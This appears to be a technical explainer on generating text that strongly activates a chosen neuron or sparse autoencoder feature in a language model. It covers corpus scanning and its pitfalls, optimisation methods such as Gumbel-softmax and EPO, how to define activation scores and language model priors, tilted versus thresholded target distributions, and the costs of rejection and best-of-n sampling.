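# Generating text that activates a chosen neuron or dictionary feature with controlled text generation methods

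## What it means to write text for a neuron or feature

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. To make its predictions, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One way to study such a number is to collect texts that make it large and look for what they have in common. Researchers usually find these texts in existing writing, but they can also have a program write them. Controlled text generation, which steers a language model towards a chosen topic or tone, offers several ways to do this. The designers of these methods mostly tested them on attributes such as sentiment, so there is less evidence about how well they work on a single neuron.

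### Tokens, activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using information from other positions. An activation is the value of one internal unit at one position. The simplest unit is a neuron, which is a single entry in a layer's vector. The model that contains the neuron is called the subject model.

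Neurons are hard to study because many of them fire on unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the likely cause as superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons.

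A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Let z be the vector of d numbers that the subject model computes at one token. The SAE first computes

h(z) = ReLU(z·W_enc + b_enc),

where W_enc and b_enc are learned weights and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result has m entries, with m much larger than d. The SAE then rebuilds the original vector as ẑ = h(z)·W_dec + b_dec. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises active entries, so that only a few entries of h(z) differ from zero on any given token. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the subject model's activation space, and ideally to one concept. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such directions. Shu and colleagues cite dictionaries of 128,000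 entries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 32 times the length of the vectors they decompose.

Methods for writing text treat neurons and SAE directions alike, so "feature" can refer to either when its activation is the target. Features vary widely in what activates them. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) uses a test set of 205 SAE features, sorted by density (the share of tokens on which the feature fires), by the breadth of vocabulary that activates them, and by locality. A local feature fires sharply on single tokens, while a global one, such as a detector for French, can stay active over a whole paragraph.

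The other ingredient is the probability that a language model gives to a text. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text x of n tokens is the product of these,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

and the average of −log p per token is the text's cross-entropy. Lower values mean more predictable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, measured 12-token slices of the Pile, a large public corpus, with the open model Pythia-12B and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A value of 3.7 means that the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

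### Scanning a corpus, and what the scan misses

Researchers usually interpret a feature by running the subject model over a large corpus, recording the feature's activation throughout, and looking for what the passages with the highest activations share. The highest activation in the corpus, called the dataset maximum, also serves as a reference for comparing features whose activations have different scales. Sometimes the top passages contain a lot of irrelevant material, so Shu and colleagues describe a variant that deletes tokens while the passage keeps at least half its original activation. The trimmed passages turn up more relevant examples, but with some loss of precision.

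Scanning a corpus finds genuine text, and one pass serves thousands of features at once, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) acknowledge in *ADAPT* while arguing for an alternative. But scanning is the less efficient choice for someone who cares about only a handful of features, or about a combination that no existing scan covers.

One weakness of searching a corpus is that it can only find text the corpus contains. The fifth neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B fires on phrases that introduce examples. Using a gradient-guided search that swaps tokens, Thompson and colleagues found that it also fires strongly on the misspelling "exmaple" and on doubled phrases such as "ie example, if". A corpus would have to be very large to include either. Among texts with a cross-entropy of about 4, which is ordinary for strings of that length, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above the best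 passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

That advantage may not be general. In the same work, Thompson and colleagues compared their search with a scan of 100 million tokens, using 50 random directions in each of seven layers. The search did clearly better with no limit on cross-entropy, but the scan did slightly better once they discarded generated texts with a cross-entropy above 6. Random directions are neither neurons nor SAE features, but the comparison suggests that much of what generation adds is unusual text, which is rare in a corpus.

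The second weakness, which is harder to notice, is that properties of text occur together in any corpus, so a list of top passages cannot separate the property that activates the feature from the ones that accompany it. For instance, if a concept appears in the corpus mostly in German, the top passages will not show whether the feature responds to the concept or to the language.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. The sentences came from four sources, which were Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a set of online novels. For each sentence, the team took the final-layer vector at the marker that BERT places before its input. They then listed the ten sentences from each source that gave each neuron its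 highest values. On the Quora questions, neuron 221 looked like a detector for questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections were historical statements that opened with a date, and those from the novels showed characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-activating and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were real properties of the sentences. But the patterns changed with the source, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern in a unit's top ten sentences seems to be weak evidence that the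 unit means anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. Each source occupies a region of BERT's activation space distinct enough that a linear classifier can identify a sentence's source from its vector. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences furthest along a given direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, whether or not the direction encodes it. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions. Some meanings did hold across sources. The team checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across five bands of increasing activation. It did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single source, and for 1.9% in all four sources.

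The study covered whole-sentence vectors in the last layer of one model and predates SAEs for language models, so the effect size may be quite different for an SAE feature. The underlying problem does not depend on those details. A generator can help because it can vary one property of a text while keeping the others fixed, and can write sentences that no single source contains.

Generation does not fully remove the problem. A generator needs some constraint to keep its output natural, and for text that constraint usually comes from a language model, which learned its own habits from a corpus. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the same tension for images. With weak constraints, the images avoid misleading correlations but have little to do with real inputs. Strengthening the constraints makes the images more realistic but brings the misleading correlations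 back, and the researcher can no longer tell what came from the network and what came from the constraint. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every interpretation on several datasets, and the same caution would apply to texts that one generator wrote in one register.

### Why optimisation works on images and struggles with text

The idea of writing an input for a neuron comes from research on vision. An image is a grid of continuous numbers, and a neuron's activation changes smoothly as those numbers change. A program can therefore start from random noise, compute the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel, adjust the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeat. Olah and colleagues found that this procedure alone produces noise and high-frequency patterns that activate the network but don't resemble real images. Adding constraints that discourage such noise produced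 recognisable textures and objects.

Text cannot be changed gradually in this way. As Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?*, a pixel can shift gradually from green to red, but nothing lies between the words "green" and "red". A program can still adjust the embedding vectors, which are continuous, but the adjusted vectors need not correspond to any token. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised unconstrained one-token input vectors for 924 BERT neurons and reached a mean activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.28. The cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest word was 0.124, lower than that between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

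Baeumel and colleagues see the gap as a warning about interpreting neurons through words, since words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential. But BERT never receives the vectors that produce the higher activations in ordinary use, and a neuron's behaviour on inputs that cannot occur tells us little about its role in processing real text. This is a reason to stay with real tokens when studying what a feature does with language, even if they activate it less.

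The search space is enormous even when restricted to real tokens. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁴ strings of 12 tokens. If fluent text leaves around 40 plausible choices at each step, as the cross-entropy figure from the Pile implies, about 10¹⁹ of those strings are fluent. This estimate combines numbers from two different models and is only accurate to an order of magnitude or so, but even with a large error, fluent strings would be a tiny fraction of the total, so a search that optimizes only activation will almost surely end in gibberish.

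Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, made the first notable attempt to bridge the gap between continuous optimisation and discrete tokens. They let each position in the input hold a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and then forced the mixture to narrow. For position t, with adjustable scores x_t, the mixture is

P_t = softmax[(log softmax(x_t) + g_t) / τ],

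where softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to one, g_t is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. At a high τ the weights are almost even. As τ falls, nearly all the weight moves to a few words, and at the end the program reads off the top word at each position. This is the Gumbel-softmax trick. Because the mixture is continuous throughout, gradient ascent can act on x_t.

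The subject model was Imaginet, a small network in which one half predicts the next word of an image caption and the other predicts visual features of the scene. On 160 randomly chosen neurons, the Gumbel-softmax method found five-word inputs with higher activations than a search of a large corpus from the same domain. Three simpler relaxations, including free optimisation of the embeddings, did worse than the corpus search. For one visual neuron, the corpus search found "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44, and the Gumbel-softmax method found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64.46 (the misspelling comes from the model's dictionary).

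The second string is a list of foods plus one word that isn't a food. It is hardly English, but it is still informative. Captions always contain function words such as "a" and "and", so the top captions for a visual neuron might suggest that it depends on grammar. The optimised inputs for the visual half rarely had function words, while those for the language half sometimes kept them just before the predicted word, as in "campbell lawn raincoat under an" for a neuron tied to "umbrella". Generated inputs therefore separated a neuron's response to content from its response to grammar, which the corpus could not do. The result comes from measured neurons, but in a network far smaller and simpler than current language models.

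The method did not transfer to BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, so the method only had to improve on that sentence. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence became gibberish. In many other runs, the method could not get back to its starting activation, and it sometimes failed even when it had only one word to change. They report no success rate, so the evidence for failure consists of individual examples.

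Two of these cases suggest why. In one, the best word for the position was "hands", but the narrowing mixture gave it almost no weight early on and could not recover it. The result was three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. In the other, the neuron fired on "for" but hardly at all on the tokens with the closest embeddings, so there was no gradient to follow toward "for". The same method did fairly well at recovering a sentence from a whole layer's activations, especially in early layers. The relaxation therefore seems sound, and the weak point seems to be the search for a single neuron's peak activation.

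Later work has mostly dropped the continuous mixture. Some methods swap actual tokens and use gradients only to suggest which swaps to try. Controlled generation instead has a language model write the text, so the text is fluent by default and the main difficulty is steering the model toward text that activates the chosen neuron or feature.

### Three aims

"Text that activates this feature" can mean several things, and the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B makes the differences concrete.

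A researcher may want the text that activates a neuron or feature most strongly. Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on one neuron, and the highest activation they found was 10.16, on a near-gibberish string ending in "example,". Such a text shows how strongly the feature can activate and may expose the circuitry behind it, but Thompson and colleagues warn that the strongest prompts may not represent a feature's typical behaviour. Below an activation of about 5, the same neuron fires on many prompts that have nothing to do with examples.

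Someone who wants to know what the feature does in ordinary language needs a fair sample of activating texts, in which common triggers appear often and rare ones rarely. Such a sample has to be drawn from a stated target distribution. This is usually the tilted distribution, which reweights a language model's probabilities in favour of texts that activate the feature. An optimiser can't produce a fair sample because it searches for the text with the highest activation and doesn't measure how common weaker activating texts are. However, a fair sample can miss rare triggers. It would consist largely of phrases like "for example", and the misspelling "exmaple" might never appear.

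Coverage means finding every kind of word, phrase or context that makes the feature fire, regardless of how common it is. For this neuron the list would include "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspellings. A method aimed at coverage has to make its outputs differ from one another, which distorts how often each pattern appears. Olah and colleagues did this for images by adding a term that rewards differences between the results. For one neuron, plain optimisation had produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. The varied set included images without eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and even included a spoon of a similar texture and colour. Rewarding differences also introduced irrelevant details into some images, so the researcher has to check each apparent pattern separately.

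For a feature that fires on a single word, the strongest text, a typical text and a complete list would look much alike, but they differ for a feature with a broad vocabulary. Whether an output counts as a success can therefore depend on the aim. When all of a method's texts rely on one or a few trigger patterns, the method has collapsed. This doesn't matter if the aim is to find the strongest text, but it defeats the aim of coverage. If the aim is a fair sample, the texts alone cannot show whether the method has failed, because a feature that really has one dominant trigger would produce the same set.

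## Setting the target: the activation score and the language model prior

The program needs a target it can compute, whatever the researcher's aim. The activation score f(x) measures, as a single number, how strongly text x activates the feature. The language model's probability p(x) serves as a prior that keeps the search close to natural text. The choices made in defining each number affect what a method writes and whether its scores can be compared with published ones.

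### One number from many positions

On a text of n tokens, the feature has n activations, a₁, …, aₙ. The usual ways to combine them are to take the last, the largest or the mean.

These rules behave differently as a text grows. In most current language models, though not in BERT, the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so adding a token at the end leaves all earlier activations unchanged. The maximum can therefore rise but never fall. The last-token score can fall at any step, because it uses only the newest token's activation. The mean falls whenever the new activation is below the average so far.

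If the activation score is the maximum over all tokens, a partial text that already contains a strong trigger keeps at least that score however the text ends. A method that writes one token at a time can therefore place the trigger early and let the prior finish the sentence. Tokens after the peak cannot have influenced it, so someone looking for the trigger can ignore them. If the score is the activation on the last token, the text has to end on the trigger. Cardoso and colleagues, who use the last-token score, give the hypothetical example of a feature that fires only on the token "foo". A search that only appends tokens would produce "foo foo foo", because each new token becomes the one that is scored. Improving the words before a single "foo" might give a better text, so their search also inserts tokens in the middle.

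Appending tokens cannot lower the maximum, but replacing or inserting a token can, because it can change the activation at that position and at every later one. A 36-token text always scores at least as high as its own first 12 tokens, so the maximum tends to grow with length, and a fair comparison needs texts of equal length. If the text follows a fixed prefix, the score should exclude activations on the prefix. Otherwise, a prefix that activates the feature sets a minimum score, and the method cannot distinguish between texts whose own activations stay below it.

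The mean suits global features, such as a detector for French. If a feature fires on one token in a 36-token text, its mean is a thirty-sixth of its peak, and the easiest way to raise the mean is to repeat the trigger. Graham and colleagues tried both the maximum and the mean on 102 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), Thompson and colleagues' token-swapping search, beat the top corpus passages on about 95% of features when the target was the maximum and on 67% when it was the mean. The corpus passages should have been easier to beat on the mean, because Graham and colleagues chose them for their high peaks, and such passages often have low means.

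Using the mean also reversed the ranking of methods. A search with no penalty for unnatural text beat EPO on 68% of features under the mean and on 6% under the maximum, although the comparison included only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Repetition may partly explain this, since a repeated word is easy to predict and, if it is the right word, activates the feature each time. Graham and colleagues recommend the maximum.

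The choice of position matters even more when the target combines two features. If each fires only on its own narrow set of tokens, there may be no token on which both fire, and no text will score well on both at the last position. Cardoso and colleagues combine the two activations as

f(x) = (f₁(x)^0.1 + f₂(x)^0.1)^10,

which strongly favours balance. Activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120, while 10 and 0 give only 10. In a brief experiment, this worked for pairs in which at least one feature stays active over a wide context. For a feature tied to Marvel films and another tied to magnets, the search found a text containing "Stark magnet".

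### Reading the feature before its threshold

The next decision is which number to take from each position. For an SAE feature, the obvious choice is the SAE's output,

hᵢ = max(0, uᵢ), with uᵢ = z·wᵢ + bᵢ,

where z is again the subject model's vector, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the feature's encoder weights and bias. The trouble is that this output is nearly always zero. Graham and colleagues excluded features that fire on more than 2% of tokens, so the output of every feature in their benchmark is zero at least 98% of the time. Where uᵢ is negative, a small change to the input leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero as well. That leaves EPO without guidance on which tokens to swap. A method without gradients still has a problem, since it cannot tell a text that almost activates the feature from one that has nothing to do with it.

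Methods therefore score the value before the threshold, uᵢ, or the dot product of z with the feature's direction. Both still vary when the feature is silent, so they can show whether a search is getting closer to activating it. The feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which the SAE adds back when it rebuilds z. The two usually differ somewhat, so scores based on them can rank texts differently.

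Neither score is comparable with a published activation. Neuronpedia, a website that shows top passages and statistics for many SAE features, reports activations after the threshold. An implementation of EPO for Gemma 1 2B used the dot product with the decoder direction, without the SAE's bias or scaling factor. Leaving out the bias changes the ratios between scores as well as their levels. If the bias is −6, for example, dot products of 8 and 10 with the encoder direction become activations of 2 and 4, so a text with a 25% higher dot product activates the feature twice as much.

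In newer SAEs, a feature can be silent even when uᵢ is positive. Graham and colleagues used SAEs from two families, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Gemma Scope uses a JumpReLU, which outputs zero until uᵢ passes a threshold learned for that feature. Llama Scope was trained with a Top-K rule, which keeps only the K largest entries at each token, so whether a feature fires depends on how strongly all the other features respond.

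The published results show signs of this mismatch. Graham and colleagues divide each score by the dataset maximum, and some of the results are negative, as low as −4.36. A thresholded output cannot be negative, so they probably read the value before the threshold. The top corpus passages, scored the same way, ranged from −1.77 to 35.38 with a mean of 0.85. None could exceed 1 if the score and the dataset maximum measured the same thing under the same conditions. This makes it hard to interpret their reported average for EPO of 3.1 times the dataset maximum. Their win rates are more reliable because they compare methods on the same feature with the same score, so the divisor cancels out.

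The dataset maximum also depends on how much text was scanned. Neuronpedia's pages for one GPT-2 Small SAE are based on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature that fires on 0.001% of tokens, the lower limit in Graham and colleagues' benchmark, would fire only about 31 times in that sample, and the largest of those activations could easily be well below what the feature reaches in a larger corpus. The scan behind the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B covered about 160 times as much text.

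For random directions, Thompson and colleagues set the scale without a corpus. They scored 1,024 strings of random tokens on each direction and expressed every later score as a number of standard deviations above the average for those strings. This puts directions on a common scale, but it does not show how a score compares with scores on ordinary text. For SAE features, a more direct solution is to use the pre-threshold score only to guide the search, then run each finished text through the unmodified subject model and the complete SAE, including its threshold, and report that activation. The result is comparable with a dataset maximum measured in the same way.

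The neurons that Thompson and colleagues studied in Pythia-12B have no hard threshold and can take slightly negative values, such as −0.11, so a search can use their activations directly. But many recent models have gated neurons, which compute a gate value and an input value, pass the gate value through a smooth function, and multiply the result by the input value. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), who built GLUScope, a tool for inspecting these neurons, point out that either value can be positive or negative. The four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different functions.

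A search for the largest product would mostly find texts in which both values are positive, because the smooth function shrinks negative gate values almost to zero. It would miss the neuron's behavior when the gate value is positive and the input value is negative, since the product is then negative. Covering every combination of signs may require a separate search for each. GLUScope shows how often each combination occurs in a corpus, which could help in choosing which searches to run.

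### Choosing the prior

The simplest prior is the subject model itself. A single pass through the model gives both the activations and the next-token probabilities, so checking naturalness takes little extra computation. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B as both the subject model and the prior.

Thompson and colleagues also allow a different model as the prior, provided that the two models share a tokenizer (the rule that splits text into tokens). EPO follows gradients from both models back to the same tokens, which is impossible if the models split the text differently. Any other method that combines the two models token by token also needs a shared tokenizer, but a method that scores only finished texts does not, because each model can split the text in its own way. Thompson and colleagues report that larger priors take more compute to run but gave texts that people found easier to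 understand, though they give no figures for this.

The choice of prior also affects which texts are common in the tilted distribution. A model trained mostly on web pages and code will produce a trigger in those settings, while a model tuned for conversation will tend to produce it in the kind of text people send to assistants. A researcher who wants a fair sample of what the feature does in ordinary language therefore has to decide which kind of language counts as ordinary.

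The first token needs special care because the model has only the marker that starts a text to predict it from. In the EPO runs on Gemma 1 2B, the model's predictions at that point concentrated on odd fragments, including "increa", "secon" and "maneu", which dominated the start of the generated texts. The implementation also used the model's predictions to propose replacement tokens, but switching that off did not help, because the fluency penalty itself favoured the fragments. Placing the usual chat prefix, including the marker that opens the user's turn, before every text led to first tokens that made sense, though they were not necessarily varied.

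The prefix changes the target as well as the starting point. The prior becomes p(x | prefix), the probability of the text given the prefix. The subject model usually reads the prefix too, which can change the activation at every later position. A text that scores well after a chat prefix may score differently without one, so a clean re-read should use the same prefix or include scores both with and without it.

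Cardoso and colleagues use the prior only as a limit, subtracting a penalty from the score for the amount by which a text's cross-entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. Below that threshold, a very predictable sentence has no advantage over a slightly unusual one, so the score does not push the search towards bland or repetitive text. This is a sensible choice for a researcher who wants the fluent text with the highest activation. It does not produce a fair sample, because it ignores how common each text is as long as the text is fluent enough.

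### Deriving the tilted distribution

Once f and p are fixed, the researcher has to decide how to trade one against the other. Suppose a generator produces text x with probability q(x). A natural goal is a high average activation without moving far from the prior. The standard measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x) / p(x)],

where the sum runs over all texts. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. The goal is then to maximise

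J(q) = Σ q(x) f(x) − (1/β) KL(q‖p).

The strength β controls the penalty for departing from the prior p. When β is small, the penalty is large and the generator stays close to p. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes this penalty as a common addition to reinforcement learning that preserves fluency and diversity. Training for reward alone can lead to degenerate text.

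The best q has an exact form. Define the tilted distribution

π(x) = p(x) exp(β f(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(β f(x)).

The number Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the activation gives

f(x) = (1/β) (log[π(x) / p(x)] + log Z).

Substituting this into J(q), the terms in log p(x) cancel and leave

J(q) = (1/β) (log Z − KL(q‖π)).

Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖π) is never negative, reaching zero only when q equals π. J is therefore largest when q is the tilted distribution π, which makes π the best possible generator for this trade-off.

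Adding a constant to every activation multiplies every weight in the formula by the same factor, which cancels out in Z. Leaving out an SAE feature's bias therefore has no effect on the tilted distribution, although it makes ratios of scores misleading. Multiplying every activation by a constant does change the distribution, because it is equivalent to multiplying β by that constant. Cardoso and colleagues found that activations vary from feature to feature and are typically much higher in later layers, so the same β can tilt the distribution slightly for one feature and extremely for another. Dividing each feature's score by its dataset maximum makes β more comparable across features, provided that the score and the maximum measure the feature's activation in the same way.

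EPO maximises f(x) minus λ times the mean cross-entropy, where λ sets the weight on fluency. For a text of n tokens, the mean cross-entropy is −log p(x) / n, so multiplying the objective by n/λ gives log p(x) + (n/λ) f(x). Apart from a constant, this is the logarithm of the tilted distribution with β = n/λ. EPO therefore searches for the most probable text under a tilted distribution. Thompson and colleagues used 12-token texts and values of λ from 0.1 to 10, which correspond to β from 120 down to 1.2. At β = 1.2, one extra unit of activation makes up for a prior probability about three times lower, while at β = 120 it outweighs practically any difference in probability. For 36-token texts, the same λ gives a β three times as high.

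### What the strength does to four texts

A small example shows how quickly the tilt outweighs the language model prior. Suppose only four texts are possible, and texts that activate the feature more strongly are rarer. The last three columns give each text's share of the tilted distribution.

| Text | Prior probability | Activation | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 71.1% | 17.9% | 0.01% |
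| B | 0.09 | 2 | 19.3% | 13.2% | 0.06% |
| C | 0.009 | 4 | 5.3% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| D | 0.001 | 8 | 4.3% | 59.2% | 99.6% |
| Average activation | | | 0.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |

At β = 1, the weight of text D before normalising is 0.001 × e⁸, or about 2.98. The weights of the other three are 0.9, 0.67 and 0.49. The four weights sum to Z = 5.04, so D's share is 2.98/5.04, or 59%.

D's share of the mass rises abruptly with β, from 4% at β = 0.5 to most of it at β = 1 and nearly all of it at β = 2. D overtakes A at β ≈ 0.85, where e^(8β) makes up for D's prior probability being 900 times lower. At β = 2, a perfect sampler would have only about a 31% chance of drawing anything other than D in 100 texts.

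A method that repeatedly returns the same text may therefore be sampling correctly from a target distribution that gives that text most of the probability. Lowering β would then help, but changing the method would not. The same arithmetic applies if A to D are groups of texts, each with its own trigger pattern. At high β, the sampled sentences could differ in wording and still all rely on group D's pattern.

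A researcher can try several values of β and look at the texts from each. EPO similarly keeps the best text for each of eight values of λ, because Thompson and colleagues found no reliable way to choose a value in advance.

### Tilting or setting a threshold

The alternative to a soft tilt is to keep only texts with an activation of at least some value η:

π_η(x) = p(x) / P(f ≥ η) if f(x) ≥ η, and 0 otherwise,

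where P(f ≥ η) is the total prior probability of the texts that qualify. With η = 2 in the example, text A disappears, and B, C and D have shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. With η = 4, C has 90% and D has 10%. Texts above the threshold keep their proportions from the prior, and their activations make no further difference.

A fair sample is then a text that the prior would write, given that the feature's activation is at least η. Texts that don't activate the feature have zero probability, whereas the soft tilt at β = 1 still gives A 18% of the mass. For an SAE feature, the SAE's own threshold can serve as η. The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B would need a threshold of about 5 to exclude its unrelated triggers.

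The soft tilt raises the average activation more efficiently than the threshold. At β = 1, it reaches an average of 5.4 with a KL divergence from the prior of 3.8, while the threshold at 4 reaches 4.4 with a divergence of 4.6. But the tilt does this partly by giving most of the probability mass to D, the rarest text, which makes it a poor choice for someone who wants to know what the feature usually does.

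The main practical problem with a threshold is that it gives a search very little guidance, because every text below η has a weight of exactly zero, however close it is to the threshold. Zhao and colleagues met this problem when they trained a generator to find outputs that a reward model rated poorly. Their soft target was p(x) exp(−β r(x)), where the minus sign favours low rewards r. In limited testing, the thresholded version did worse. They suspect this is because the soft target always pushes the generator towards lower rewards, whereas the generator learns nothing from the threshold when no sample qualifies. Their experiments covered language model outputs, not neurons or SAE features. The problem should be more severe for a sparse feature, because almost no text sampled from the prior will make it fire.

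## Sampling many texts and keeping the best

The most direct method is to sample many texts from a language model, score each one with a program, and keep those that activate the feature. This needs no search or gradients, and every text it returns is an unaltered sample from the model, so it reads like the model's ordinary output. However, most features are inactive in nearly every text, so finding texts that activate one usually takes many samples.

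### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws a text x from the prior p, computes f(x), keeps x if f(x) is at least η, and otherwise discards it and draws again. Let w = P(f ≥ η) be the probability that a single draw qualifies. Since a draw produces a given qualifying text x with probability p(x), a kept text is x with probability p(x)/w, which is exactly the threshold distribution π_η. The procedure does not require computing w.

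*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this procedure under the name "rewind-and-repeat". The procedure takes 1/w draws on average, and the kept texts have a KL divergence of log(1/w) from the prior.

The result is exact only if the program samples from the same p that appears in the target. Many text generators lower the temperature or cut off unlikely tokens by default, which changes the prior. The cut-off would tend to remove rare triggers such as the misspelling "exmaple".

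Rejection sampling can also draw from the soft tilt. The program keeps each text with probability exp(β(f(x) − F)), where F is a number that no activation exceeds. For the four texts A to D, with β = 1 and F = 8, this takes about 590 draws per kept text. For a real feature, F is unknown. The dataset maximum is a poor substitute because generated texts can exceed it, and the program would then keep the strongest texts less often than it should. Setting F higher to be safe multiplies the number of draws by e^β for each extra unit.

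### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws n texts and returns the one with the highest activation. The amount of compute is fixed in advance, but the method returns a text even if the feature fired in none of the n texts.

The selection changes the distribution by a limited amount. Give each text a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the prior's probability that lies on texts with lower activations. If no two texts tie and no single text is very probable, the rank of a random draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes a text of rank u more or less probable by that factor. No text becomes more than n times as probable as before. The average of log u over selected texts is −1/n, which gives

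KL = log n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 200 this is 4.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms), and for n = 2,000 it is 6.6.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many earlier papers treated as the exact divergence, is an upper bound, and that the gap can grow without limit when a few texts have much of the probability. If a model can produce only two texts, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however large n is. A model rarely produces the same long free-form text twice, so the formula is nearly exact for such texts as long as their scores differ.

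The SAE's threshold gives most texts a score of zero on a sparse feature, so their scores often tie. Ties bring the result of best-of-n sampling closer to the prior. If the score recorded only whether the feature fired, and the feature fired in 0.5% of texts, best-of-200 would lie 2.7 nats from the prior, compared with 4.3 nats without ties.

Best-of-n samples from neither the tilted distribution nor the threshold distribution. From the four texts, best-of-200 returns B 13% of the time, C 68% and D 18%. Its average activation is 4.5 at a divergence of 4.0, while the tilt at β = 1 reaches an average of 5.4 at a divergence of 3.8. The proportions also depend on n, so they don't show how common each trigger is in ordinary text. Rejection is a better choice for a researcher who wants a fair sample.

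Best-of-n is usually used to choose a chatbot's answer, with a learned reward model estimating the quality that people care about. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes how selection can then favor answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Here the score is the activation itself, which the program reads directly from the subject model.

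Best-of-n is also a slow way to find extreme activations. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 200 texts would lie about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Thompson and colleagues estimate that reaching 7.5 standard deviations would take around a trillion draws, though an exact calculation for the normal distribution gives closer to 30 trillion. They measured the standard deviation on strings of random tokens, and samples from a language model may produce high scores more often. Even so, finding the strongest possible text requires some kind of search.

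### How many draws a rare feature needs

If a feature fires on each token independently with probability d, the chance that it never fires in a 50-token text is (1 − d)⁵⁰. For d = 1 in 10,000 this is 99.5%, so the feature fires in about one text in 200. The chance that it fires in at least one of 200 sampled texts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Share of texts in which it fires | Average draws per success | Chance of success in 200 draws |
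|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 20 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 2,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 20,000 | 1% |

If a feature fires on a fraction d of tokens, getting one firing text takes about 1/d tokens on average. Text length makes little difference, because shorter texts use fewer tokens but succeed less often. For a feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 600 draws of 50 tokens each. Collecting 50 firing texts takes about 10,000 draws, or half a million tokens.

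Many features are more common than this. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three kinds of SAE with 32 active features per token, and the median feature fires on 0.24%, 0.43% or 1.10% of tokens, depending on the kind. Even at 0.24%, a feature would appear in about one text in nine if its firings were independent. But larger dictionaries contain rarer features. In a dictionary of a million features with 32 active per token, the average feature fires on about 1 in 31,000 tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the logarithm of the firing rate is roughly normally distributed, so a minority of common features would raise the average and most features would be rarer than it.

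These rates count any activation above zero. A researcher who sets η at half the dataset maximum will need more draws.

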